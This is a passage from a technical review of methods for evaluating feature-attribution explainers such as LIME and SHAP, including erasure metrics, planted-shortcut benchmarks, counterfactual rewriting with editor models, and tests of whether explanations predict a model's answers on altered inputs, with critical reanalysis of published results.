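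Six methods make only 15 pairs, so the gain over the best erasure metric is two pairs on Adult and one on the reviews. Some of the pairs are also easy, since one of the six methods is the known answer and another is random.

### What the Adult and review results support

The individual scores on Adult are more informative than the correlations.

| Source of highlights | Known features found | Comprehensiveness | Flip rate, erasure | Flip rate, search |
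|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 0.166 | 38.1% | 35.7% |
| LIME | 64.7% | 0.123 | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| Decision boundary | 31.7% | 0.140 | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| Anchors | 23.3% | 0.137 | 31.6% | 20.7% |
| Omission | 10.3% | 0.031 | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Random | 7.5% | 0.022 | 5.9% | 6.8% |

Comprehensiveness wrongly ranks LIME below Anchors and the decision-boundary method, apparently because erasure replaces a feature with a vector of zeros, which is not a value the feature can take. For the decision-boundary highlights, erasure flipped 38.1% of the predictions, while the search, which tries every category a feature can take, flipped only 27.4%. At least a tenth of the predictions therefore changed under erasure but would not have changed for any real value. Anchors has a similar excess. This is direct evidence that erasure can raise a highlight's score because of the model's response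 to an impossible input, and it supports the counterfactual approach more strongly than the two extra pairs do.

The perfect correlation is fragile. The test set has a stated size of 15,682 records, and a tenth of that is about 1,568, so the correct ordering of omission and random choice depends on a difference of about one record. LIME's lead over the decision-boundary method is about 17 records. Dividing by distance had no effect here, because changing one category always gives a distance of $\sqrt 2$. It helped the softer score, which ranked the methods perfectly on Adult only after the division.

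Omission's fifth place for comprehensiveness in the table is hard to explain. Omission is supposed to choose the feature whose removal has the largest effect, which for a single feature is almost the definition of comprehensiveness, so it should have ranked near the top. Perhaps the implementation removed features differently, or also counted removals that raised the probability. The comparison of tests can still be valid, since it needs only six sets of highlights of varying quality, but the figures are a poor guide to the explainers themselves.

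On the reviews, the flip rate hardly separates good highlights from bad ones. Changing one randomly chosen word flipped 87% of the predictions, and the printed rates for LIME and Anchors are 91% and 92%. The vectors can be adjusted freely and need not correspond to any word, so changing almost any position in the text is enough to flip the prediction. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the distance. The paper gives a flip rate of 0.1099 for the logistic regression's own highlights, but the score of 12.26 and mean distance of 0.0775 beside it imply about 0.95, so 0.1099 is probably a misprint. The softer scores on the reviews also do not match their formula. They equal one divided by the distance, although applying the formula correctly gives the same order.

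A more important error is in the sufficiency column, where the paper ranks omission ahead of the decision-boundary method. Lower values are better, and the printed values are 0.4325 for random choice, 0.4337 for the decision-boundary method and 0.4377 for omission. Ranked by these values, sufficiency orders 14 of the 15 pairs correctly, which gives a $\tau$ of 0.867 instead of the 0.6 the paper reports. Unless the values are misprints too, sufficiency ties with the counterfactual score on the reviews.

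The distance also has a flaw that follows from the model. This logistic regression has a separate weight vector $v_j$ for each position in the text, and its output before conversion to a probability is $s = b + \sum_j v_j \cdot w_j$. The smallest change to the word in position $j$ that brings $s$ to zero has length

$$\frac{|s|}{\lVert v_j \rVert}.$$

For a given review, the distance therefore depends only on the size of the weights at the highlighted position, not on the contribution of the word there, $v_j \cdot w_j$. A highlight on an unremarkable word in a heavily weighted position would score better than one on a decisive word in a lightly weighted position.

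Even on categorical data, the feature that contributes most to a prediction may not be one that can flip it. Suppose a model adds 2 for a person's marital status and 0.5 for their occupation to a constant of −1.5, giving a positive output of 1. Every other marital status would add at least 1.5, so changing it alone leaves the output positive, but a different occupation could subtract 3 and make the output negative. The search would therefore count the highlight "marital status" as a failure, even though marital status contributes most.

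A further experiment on Adult used two-feature highlights from four of the methods. The counterfactual score again matched the known order, but all three erasure metrics misordered one of the six pairs, ranking Anchors above the model's own answer. None of these experiments covers interactions, because a logistic regression only adds up contributions before converting the total to a probability. It therefore cannot represent a word such as "not" that reverses the effect of another.

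### Additive models and small trees

When features interact, the true contribution of each one is harder to define. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) uses models that are sums of separate effects, each of which may combine its own group of features in any way. An effect's contribution is its output. If two features enter the model only through a joint effect, neither has a true contribution of its own, but LIME and SHAP still score them separately. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore link each effect to every score that shares a feature with it, then compare the total of the effects with the total of the scores in each linked group.

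One study tested five explainers on about 2,000 generated formulas and on models trained on real data. The explainers' errors grew with the number of features and the number and size of the interactions. For the trained models, the study reports the cosine distance between true and estimated contributions, which is 0 when their directions match perfectly and 1 when their directions are unrelated. On three tabular datasets, SHAP's distance never exceeded 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95.

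The design favours SHAP, however. Shapley values do not mix separate effects, and within each group they add up to the group's output minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before comparing, so exact Shapley values would get a perfect score by construction. For LIME, they multiply each slope by the feature's value. If an effect is $x^2$ and $x = 1$, the contribution is 1 but the true slope times the value is 2, so LIME loses marks even when its slope is correct. Carmichael and Scheirer note that the benchmark can show that an explainer is bad but cannot prove that one is faithful on all models.

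Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, compared LIME and SHAP with a method that computes Shapley values for the change from an input to one counterfactual that flips the prediction. Features the counterfactual leaves unchanged therefore score zero. On a decision tree that used three of five features, LIME gave the two unused features non-zero scores for every input, while SHAP and the counterfactual method gave them zero. LIME's scores for those features were small, consistent with the proof that they are zero apart from sampling noise. A test that only checks whether a score is zero would count this noise as a serious failure.

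The counterfactual scores had the opposite weakness. The model uses the feature at the root of the tree for every input, but that feature got a non-zero score in only 44% of the explanations. Meulemeester and colleagues say that their comparison does not assess quality, because researchers do not agree on what a correct explanation is.

### Planted shortcuts

A readable model may be unlike the models people want explained. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) instead used complex models and planted the important features in the training data. They inserted artificial tokens into copies of real texts, labelled the copies according to those tokens, and added them to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger. They then trained two kinds of text classifier, BERT (a language model from 2018) and an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network).

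Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on test texts that all contained the shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts. This supports the claim that the models trained on the mixed data used the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues then measured what share of the planted tokens appeared at the top of each explainer's ranking. The ranges below cover two sentiment datasets and one of toxic comments. "Gradient size" means the length of the gradient with respect to a token's embedding. LIME used 3,000 samples.

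| Planted shortcut | LIME, BERT | Gradient size, BERT | LIME, LSTM | Gradient size, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| A token that counts only if another is present | 0.59–0.88 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Two tokens whose order sets the label | 0.71–0.78 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.51–0.56 |

No explainer performed best on both models, and success with one token did not carry over to two. Small choices also affected the results. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking its length cut the result on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. LIME did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word placeholder than when it deleted them. It also usually did better with that placeholder than with BERT's mask marker. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because the placeholder appeared during the classifier's training on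 the task and the marker did not. If so, using altered inputs that resembled what the classifier was trained on improved LIME's highlights, even when those inputs were not realistic text.

It is less certain which tokens a model relies on when the shortcut has two tokens. Every text in the synthetic test set contained the complete shortcut, so a model that ignored the second token could also have scored 100%. Bastings and colleagues scattered single shortcut tokens through some of the ordinary training texts without changing the labels. They did this to keep the synthetic texts from being off-manifold, but it should also have discouraged reliance on one token. However, they did not measure how much each model relied on each token, so a result near 0.5 might mean that the explainer missed a token or that the model hardly used it. All their figures come from one training run per model.

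### Benchmarks since 2025

Newer benchmarks try to keep altered inputs similar to the model's training data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird images whose training data include birds with parts missing. Removing a wing therefore produces an image of a kind the model was trained on, and the change in the model's output serves as the wing's true importance. The paper extends the idea to silhouettes, time series and tables, and reports significant limitations across nine explainers, including LIME and KernelSHAP.

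This design determines the known importance of each part by erasing it. Training on incomplete birds addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs but not redundancy. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, as in the "A or B" model, removing one of them changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. For tabular data, the known importance is the change in output when a feature falls by one step of 0.01. This is close to a slope, while SHAP compares the input with distant baseline points, so SHAP is again scored against a different quantity from the one it computes.

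Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the labels from the features that the trained model uses, and base the correct answers on the features the model uses. For its non-linear tasks, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) instead computes the correct answers from the formula that generated the labels. It evaluates explainers only on examples that the network classifies correctly, about 840 of 1,000 in the task with interactions. However, a network can classify an example correctly for reasons other than the formula, and a faithful explainer would then get a lower score. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this risk by specifying the models themselves by formula, but it defines the correct scores relative to a baseline input, so they are correct only for that baseline.

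*Feature salience* (2026) extends tests with planted features to images. It compares networks trained on images with a watermark that is confounded with the class, with a watermark that is balanced across classes, and with no watermark. The conclusion, given in its full title, is that a feature's salience drives explanations, not its usefulness for the task. The explanation methods in the study are gradient-based or propagate scores back through the network, so the finding does not necessarily apply to LIME.

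Erasure metrics are still used despite their ambiguity, and their definitions have changed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the names "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" but counts changes in the predicted class, so comprehensiveness becomes a decision-flip ratio and higher sufficiency is better. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) notes that the replacement chosen for a missing feature affects both the explanations and the metrics used to evaluate them. *CID* (2025) derives its importance scores from counterfactuals but still uses feature removal to compare its method with LIME and SHAP.

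## Tests that rewrite the highlighted features of a trained model

Researchers can also rank explainers by altering the features each one highlights when nobody knows which features are important to a trained network. The ranking depends heavily on how they alter those features.

Deleting the highlighted words is a questionable way to test explanations of language models that predict the next word. These models train on unbroken text, unlike BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) therefore used a second language model to rewrite the highlighted words.

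### Masking and rewriting

They first trained the second model as an editor. They took labelled texts, replaced a random 5% to 50% of the tokens (words or parts of words) with a mask marker, and appended the label and the original text. From these examples the editor learned to fill gaps with words that suit a given label. The test of an explainer then has five steps:

1. Run the model under test on a text and record its predicted class and the runner-up.
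2. Score each token by its contribution to the predicted class minus its contribution to the runner-up.
3. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
4. Give the editor the masked text with the runner-up as the label, and let it fill the gaps.
5. Run the model on the edited text. If the predicted class has not changed, repeat steps 3 to 5 with 20% masked, then 30%, and stop at 50%.

The explainer that needs the least masking ranks first. In a 20-word review, the first round rewrites two words. If those words are "superb" and "moving", the editor can replace them with "dull" and "slow". If they are "the" and "of", it can do very little.

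Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested Gemma-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. They used a version fine-tuned for each task and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained to follow requests in general and got no further training. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of short film-review excerpts (SST-2) and full film reviews (IMDB), and the topic of news items (AG-News, with four topics). Each result comes from 200 texts. They used three editors, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6 billion parameters.

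The table gives results for the fine-tuned model on SST-2 with the smallest editor. Gradient norm is a variant of "gradient size" from the planted-shortcut tests, and omission zeroes out one token at a time. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Source of highlights | Mean share masked | Flip rate | Mean share masked where the prediction flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 67.5% | 26% |
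| Omission | 35.5% | 56.5% | 24% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 20% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 23% |
| Random words | 44.6% | 22.5% | 26% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 18.5% | 27% |

Rewriting the words that gradient norm highlighted flipped 90 more of the 200 predictions than rewriting random words did, a difference far too large to be chance. Rewriting the words that KernelSHAP highlighted flipped one fewer than rewriting random words did.

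This doesn't show that KernelSHAP's scores are generally worthless. The paper does not state how many samples KernelSHAP drew, and too few would give nearly random scores. Integrated Gradients used only five steps between its baseline and the input. In the study by Bastings and colleagues, LIME drew 3,000 samples and found almost all the single-token shortcuts in BERT. The test also suits gradient norm, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change at a position. The editor's replacements measure something similar, whereas KernelSHAP compares a word's presence with its absence.

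### The cap at 50%

A text that never flips counts as 50% masked. If $r$ is the flip rate and $m$ is the mean share masked among the texts that did flip, the reported average is

$$rm + (1-r)\cdot 50\% .$$

Solving for $m$ gives the last column of the table. The values lie between 20% and 27% and do not follow the ranking, and gradient × input has the lowest. The explainers therefore differ almost entirely in how many predictions they flipped before the cap, rather than in how many words they had to mask to flip one. The column is also not a fair ranking of the explainers, because a weak explainer may flip only the easiest texts. Publishing the flip rate at each level of masking would separate the two effects.

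Some cap on masking is necessary because once half of a text is masked, the editor writes much of the text anew, and a flip is weak evidence about the highlight. But the cap leaves the test with little power when flips are rare, as they were on AG-News. With the smallest editor, between 16.5% and 24.5% of the fine-tuned model's predictions flipped, and all averages fell between 42% and 44%. Turning a sports report into a business report probably takes more new words than turning praise into criticism.

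For the instruction-tuned model on AG-News, no explainer consistently beat random words. With each of the two smaller editors, all six explainers needed more masking than random words did. With the largest editor, KernelSHAP did best, needing 37.2% masking on average against 39.2% for random words. But these averages are inconsistent with the paper's appendix, where KernelSHAP's flip rate with that editor is 19%. Even if each of those flips had needed only 10% masking, the average would be 42.4%. The other AG-News averages for that editor have the same problem, so KernelSHAP's apparent success is unreliable.

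The instruction-tuned model gave clearer results on the other two tasks, although the differences were smaller than for the fine-tuned model. Omission needed the least masking on SST-2 with the smallest editor (40.8%, against 44.8% for random words), and gradient × input needed the least on IMDB (41.2% against 45.4%). An explainer's rank on one task was a poor predictor of its rank on another.

### Are the rewritten texts realistic?

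Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also tested whether rewriting keeps the inputs in distribution. They measured how improbable each of 200 original texts was under the tested model, using the negative log-likelihood, and took the 99th percentile as a threshold. They counted any altered text above the threshold as out of distribution. The table shows the share of such texts on SST-2, averaged over masking levels from 10% to 50%.

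| Replacement for the highlighted words | Instruction-tuned, KernelSHAP highlights | Instruction-tuned, gradient-norm highlights | Fine-tuned, KernelSHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from an editor | 1.7–6.4% | 1.4–8.3% | 0.7–0.9% |
| None (deletion) | 81.4% | 19.9% | 0.6% |
| None, and attention to the words switched off | 74.1% | 80.9% | 0% |
| Mask marker | 98.5% | 94.8% | 0% |
| Unknown-word marker | 99.8% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

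For the instruction-tuned model, the editors kept nearly all texts below the threshold, but erasure usually did not. Results on AG-News were similar, with 4.5% to 7.8% of texts exceeding the threshold for the editors and 63% to 99.9% for erasure under KernelSHAP's highlights.

Deleting the words KernelSHAP highlighted pushed four times as many texts over the threshold as deleting those gradient norm highlighted. Unrealistic inputs therefore affect some explainers more than others, so a comparison based on deletion could rank them wrongly.

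The near-zero figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. The threshold is set so that about 1% of the original texts exceed it, yet none of the texts full of mask markers did, which makes them more typical than real reviews by this measure. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the low figures to fine-tuning, which they say makes a model less sensitive to the style of a text. If so, the fine-tuned model's likelihood no longer distinguishes natural from unnatural text, and a low share is not evidence that the inputs were realistic.

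Unnatural inputs may still have done little harm to that model's predictions. For each text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the explainers by how much masking they needed, once with each of the three editors and once with each of the four kinds of erasure. All seven rankings correlated strongly for the fine-tuned model, but only the editors' rankings agreed with one another for the instruction-tuned model. Erasure may thus be good enough for comparing explainers on a classifier fine-tuned for one task, while general-purpose models need something better.

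The threshold is crude because, with 200 texts, the 99th percentile depends on the two or three least likely originals. Likelihood also measures only fluency, so a fluent sentence about a different film would pass.

### The editor's share in the result

The three editors agree on the ranking, so it is repeatable, but it could still be wrong because all three learned from the same kind of examples and could share the same faults. When a prediction doesn't flip, the highlight may have been poor, or the editor may have failed to write a convincing negative review around it. For the instruction-tuned model on IMDB, the flip rate for random words was 30.0% with the smallest editor and 55.5% with the largest.

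Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model under test. The classifier of newsgroup posts described earlier treated "Posting" as a sign of atheism. An editor that had learned the same association from labelled examples could write "Posting" into any gap and flip the prediction, whichever words the explainer had chosen. The flip would correctly show that the classifier relies on "Posting", but good and bad highlights would score equally well. The random-word baseline measures how often predictions flip without a good highlight, but not whether shortcuts or ordinary edits caused the flips.

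A useful extra control would have the editor fill the same gaps when given the original class as the label. If predictions still flipped, the cause would be the rewriting itself, not the change of sentiment.

### Larger language models

No published study seems to have repeated this protocol on models much larger than Gemma-2b. Research on explainers for larger models still relies heavily on deletion. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, using versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with up to eight billion parameters. Every comparison was graded by deleting sentences from the input. Deleting whole sentences leaves grammatical text, so it probably does less damage than deleting single words, but the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2b are a reason to check.

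*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares explainers on six language models and seven prompts, with metrics that include deletion and comprehensiveness. One of the explainers, ReAgent, scores each token by replacing it with plausible alternatives, so realistic replacements are already available for these models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) comes closer to the protocol because it lists robustness under controlled counterfactual edits among its checks, on models that include Llama 3.1 70B.

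### Changing one column of a table

Tables make rewriting easier, because the possible values of a column are known and no language model has to invent them. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested LIME and SHAP in this way on three datasets about income and credit. They generated counterfactuals that flipped the prediction with DiCE, which searches for a varied set, and with an older method by Wachter and colleagues, which they restarted from random points to get more than one.

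To measure whether a feature was necessary, they let the search change only that feature. For $N$ inputs and $n$ requested counterfactuals per input, the score is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{number of distinct flipping counterfactuals found}}{nN}.$$

To measure sufficiency, they held the feature fixed and let all the others change. The score is the share of counterfactuals found with every feature free, minus the share found with this feature fixed. They applied both measures to the first, second and third feature in each explainer's ranking, for 200 inputs per dataset.

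On the German credit data, which have 20 features, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always changed the prediction. Sufficiency was close to zero on both the German credit and Adult census data. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the top features are often neither necessary nor sufficient.

These low scores are weaker evidence against LIME and SHAP than they seem. The comparison on the German credit data is between one feature and 17, and 17 features offer far more ways to flip a prediction. Sufficiency is an even harsher standard, because a search that may change 19 of 20 features will nearly always find a flip unless one feature dominates the model. Even a perfectly correct highlight would therefore score close to zero. The experiments also lack a baseline of randomly chosen single features, which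 would have shown whether the top-ranked ones were better than chance.

The order of the scores is better evidence and mostly supports the explainers, because higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones. The exception across the three datasets was the feature LIME ranked second on Adult, which was usually a person's education.

The third dataset, LendingClub, has a dominant feature, a seven-level loan grade assigned by the lender. LIME ranked it first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature alone almost always flipped the prediction when the search had to find one counterfactual, but the score fell quickly when it had to find more. Part of this fall occurs because changing a feature with few possible values can produce only a few distinct counterfactuals. The loan grade has six alternatives, so it can supply at most six of eight counterfactuals,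 or 75%. A yes/no feature can supply only one, or 12.5%.

The same arithmetic may affect the paper's most striking result. Mothilal and colleagues trained a neural network to predict hospital admission from 222 features, 200 of which were yes/no entries for patients' complaints. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature gave almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. They attribute this to the severity level that a triage nurse assigns, which LIME ranked third for about 26% of the patients. LIME may have ranked severity too low, but a severity scale also has more values to try than a yes/no complaint, which raises the score whenever the search has to find several counterfactuals.

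A weak counterfactual search can improve an explainer's score. On LendingClub, the method by Wachter and colleagues often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals when the top feature was held fixed. The measure counted these failures as evidence that the feature was sufficient.

*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applies the same kind of test to the assessment of drilling prospects. In some cases, LIME or SHAP ranks the features differently from a ranking by necessity or sufficiency. The paper hypothesizes that a feature should be necessary and sufficient in proportion to its importance, but the "A or B" model contradicts this.

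### SHAP on pairs of statements

Another way to use counterfactuals is to take two texts with known differences and check whether an explainer scores the differing words highly. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, did this with a common-sense task in which a language model has to identify illogical statements, each paired with a logical counterpart that differs in a few words. They used Gemma2-2B-chat and kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly. For the logical statements, which served as the counterfactuals, SHAP gave the altered words a higher average score than the other words in only 12% of cases.

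Yeo and colleagues attribute this result to the unrealistic word combinations on which SHAP runs the model. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Random scores would favour the altered words in roughly half of the cases, so 12% suggests something systematic. In the invented sentence "she drank a cup of gravel", the word "gravel" makes the statement illogical, but no single word makes "she drank a cup of tea" logical, because all its words fit together. SHAP measures the effect of a word's presence, so a low score for "tea" could be right. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that altered words need not always get the highest scores.

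For comparison, they used activation patching, which runs the model on both statements, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves back towards the first output. It favoured the altered words in nearly 95% of cases. However, the method is built around the difference between the two statements. If only one word differs, copying its state at the input layer restores the first statement exactly. A high rate was therefore likely, and it cannot serve as an independent standard for SHAP.

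Another result from the same paper supports replacement more directly. When Yeo and colleagues replaced the critical words with the alternatives, the model's probabilities for the two answers swapped, as expected. When they instead added random noise to the words' embeddings, the two probabilities became similar, which suggests that the noise disrupted the model's processing rather than changing the meaning.

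### Do faithful highlights produce better counterfactuals?

If rewriting a good highlight flips more predictions, then better explainers should also help a language model write counterfactuals. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FITCF*, using AG-News and SST-2. They applied four explainers to a fine-tuned BERT classifier and put the highlighted words in a prompt that asked a larger model for a counterfactual. The full method, FitCF, adds worked examples to the prompt, chosen from earlier attempts that flipped BERT's prediction. They used explainers partly because language models are poor at naming the important words themselves. When Llama3-8B did so for AG-News, its list included words absent from the text in 64.5% of cases.

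Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the faithfulness of the highlights and the quality of the counterfactuals. On AG-News, ranking the four explainers by sufficiency gave the same order as ranking them by counterfactual quality (Kendall's $\tau = 1$). But four explainers can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24. The analysis makes six comparisons, using three faithfulness metrics on each of two datasets. If these were independent, at least one perfect match would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

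The individual results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, do not show a simple link either. On AG-News, gradient highlights had the lowest comprehensiveness, 0.12 against 0.53 for LIME and SHAP, but the highest flip rate:

| Explainer, AG-News | Flip rate | Flip rate without highlighted words in the prompts for the worked examples | Edit distance divided by text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 77.0% | 41.5% | 0.99 |
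| LIME | 45.0% | 40.7% | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 42.0% | 37.5% | 0.33 |
| SHAP | 39.0% | 37.0% | 0.34 |

The edit distance explains much of this. Unlike Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editor, the language model was free to change any word. With gradient highlights, it made almost as many word edits as the original text has words, and an article rewritten that heavily can easily change topic. For the other three explainers, the highlighted words added two to five percentage points to the flip rate. Halving the number of worked examples had a larger effect, cutting LIME's flip rate from 45% to 18%.

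Another problem is that the highlights explain BERT's predictions, but the language model that wrote each counterfactual also decided whether the class had changed. A highlight can be entirely faithful to BERT and still not help flip Qwen's prediction. FitCF shows that the combination generates counterfactuals well, with flip rates of 89% to 100% on SST-2, but it is weak evidence about which explainer is faithful.

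### Image edits and stated reasons

Many recent models produce explanations in words, which can be tested much like highlights. If a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, outputs that a car must stop because the traffic light is red, one can edit the image to make the light green and ask again. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) automated this test in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. A language model picks out the visual feature that the explanation cites, an image editor alters it, and a language model acting as judge checks the new answer and the new explanation. The score is the share of tests in which both are consistent with the edit.

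On 120 questions, five models scored between 0.435 (Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B) and 0.674 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The score depended heavily on the language model that chose the features and judged the answers. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B in that role lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score to 0.555, about the score of the models ranked just below it. Changing the image editor instead lowered it only to 0.657.

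The successor, *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), has 300 questions and handles redundant features more carefully. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can correctly give the same answer after the headlights are removed, as long as it stops citing them. The benchmark also requires each edit to change more than 10% of the target region and less than 30% of the rest of the image, which still allows considerable side effects. The best of six models, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60. Ding and colleagues say that a failure is evidence of an unfaithful explanation, while a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency.

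*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses more than 5,000 pairs of images that differ by one removed object. As a control of the kind that the test on Gemma-2b lacked, the same editor also processed images with the instruction to preserve their content. Removing an object shifted the eight models' answers more than this processing did, so editing artefacts do not explain the whole effect. In an audit of 141 examples, the edit and its description were both correct in 87.9%.

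That study also shows how a pass rate can hide failures. Its binary score counts a failure only if the prediction flips and the explanation does not mention the removed object. If 5% of predictions flip, a model whose explanations never mention the object still scores 95%. The study therefore also correlates mentions of the object with how much the answer probabilities shift. By that measure, explanations written after the answer reflected the visual evidence more closely than reasoning written before it.

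For text, *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses the same idea for training. It labels a piece of information as influential by comparing a language model's answers with its counterfactual answers, then trains models such as Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B to state accurately which information they used. One baseline prompts an untrained model to name information only if the answer would change without it. Under that criterion, a model with two independent, equally good reasons for an answer would have to name neither.

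## Tests of whether an explanation predicts the model's answers on changed inputs

People often use highlights to predict a model's answers. If the word "documentary" has a high score, they expect the answer to change when that word changes. One can test this expectation by giving a predictor the explanation of one input, having it predict the model's answers on altered copies, and comparing those predictions with the model's actual answers. The predictor can be a person, a trained model or a simple rule. This test can use the same altered inputs for every explainer, unlike the masking-and-editing test.

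These tests use altered copies of an input because an explanation can reveal the model's output on the original, as the sum of the SHAP scores does. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, noticed a more direct leak in an earlier human study by Hase and Bansal, where the LIME explanations included the surrogate's prediction, which a reader could copy.

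### Hand-made passages and a threshold

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, studied models that answer questions about a text. In their opening example, the model correctly answered yes to a question that depended on whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary", which suggests that the model compared the two films. When Ye and colleagues replaced one or both occurrences with "romance", the model still answered yes every time.

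Their test turns this reasoning into a procedure:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, for example that it compares the two properties the question asks about.
2. Write realistic altered copies by hand. With two possible values for each of two properties, there are four versions of the text, including the original.
3. Run the model on all four. Set $z=1$ if the answer changes at least once and $z=0$ if it never does.
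4. Using the explanation of the original text only, add up the scores of the property words $P$: $f = \sum_{i \in P} s_i$.
5. Predict $z=1$ if $f$ is above a threshold.

The rule in the last two steps replaces a human reader. Ye and colleagues applied it to 50 yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. The model was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Its answer changed in 26 of the 50 sets, so always guessing "change" would be right 52% of the time.

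They also tested whether explanations predict that a distracting sentence will mislead a model. In one example, the question was what government position a certain woman held. The model relied on "what government position" and ignored the part that identified the woman, so an added sentence about Hillary Clinton changed its answer to "United States secretary". For 50 such "bridge" questions, they predicted an error when a large share of the question's total score fell on its main clause. For 276 questions from an adversarial version of SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, they predicted that the distractors would not mislead the model when the names and numbers in the question had high scores.

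| Basis of the prediction | Yes/no questions | Bridge questions | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common outcome | 52.0% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
| Model's confidence in its original answer | 64.0% | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| LIME | 72.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| SHAP | 72.0% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56.0% | 62.0% | 58.6% |
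| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66.0% | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | **84.0%** | **78.0%** | **70.0%** |

The last three methods score pairs of tokens, and $f$ then adds up every pair that contains a relevant word. Ye and colleagues designed the best of them. It works on attention, the weights with which each layer of the network combines information from different tokens. For the attention weights $A_i$ of layer $i$, the scores are

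$$A_i \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A_i)}{\partial A_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the model's output, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\alpha$ scales that layer's weights up from zero while the other layers compute theirs as usual. The older attention method scales all layers at once, which can distort the gradients of the lower ones.

Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise scores suit this task better, because answering depends on matching the question to the text. The evidence for pairwise scores in general is weak, since the other two pairwise methods did worse than LIME on the yes/no questions. Outside that task, the new method's lead is small. It beat SHAP by one question out of 50 on the bridge questions and LIME by about six out of 276 on SQuAD. Unlike LIME and SHAP, it also needs access to the network's internals.

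### How much the threshold flatters the results

Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize accuracy on the same questions they report, which inflates every method's accuracy. For example, the model's confidence reached 64% accuracy on the yes/no questions, but its AUC was 49.8%. The AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen set with $z=1$ has a higher score than a randomly chosen set with $z=0$, so 50% is chance. Confidence therefore had no overall ability to separate the two outcomes, and its apparent gain of 12 points over guessing came from choosing the threshold after seeing the answers.

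For 50 questions split 26 to 24, a random score with the best threshold would average 58% accuracy. It would reach 64% about one time in seven and 72% less than 1% of the time. LIME and SHAP thus did predict something, but 58% is a fairer baseline for them than 52%. With SQuAD's 276 questions, the random average falls to about 54%, which makes those results more secure. The AUCs lead to the same conclusion. On the yes/no questions they were 73.6% for LIME, 70.5% for SHAP and 87.9% for the best method, and on SQuAD they were 68.3%, 68.3% and 72.1%.

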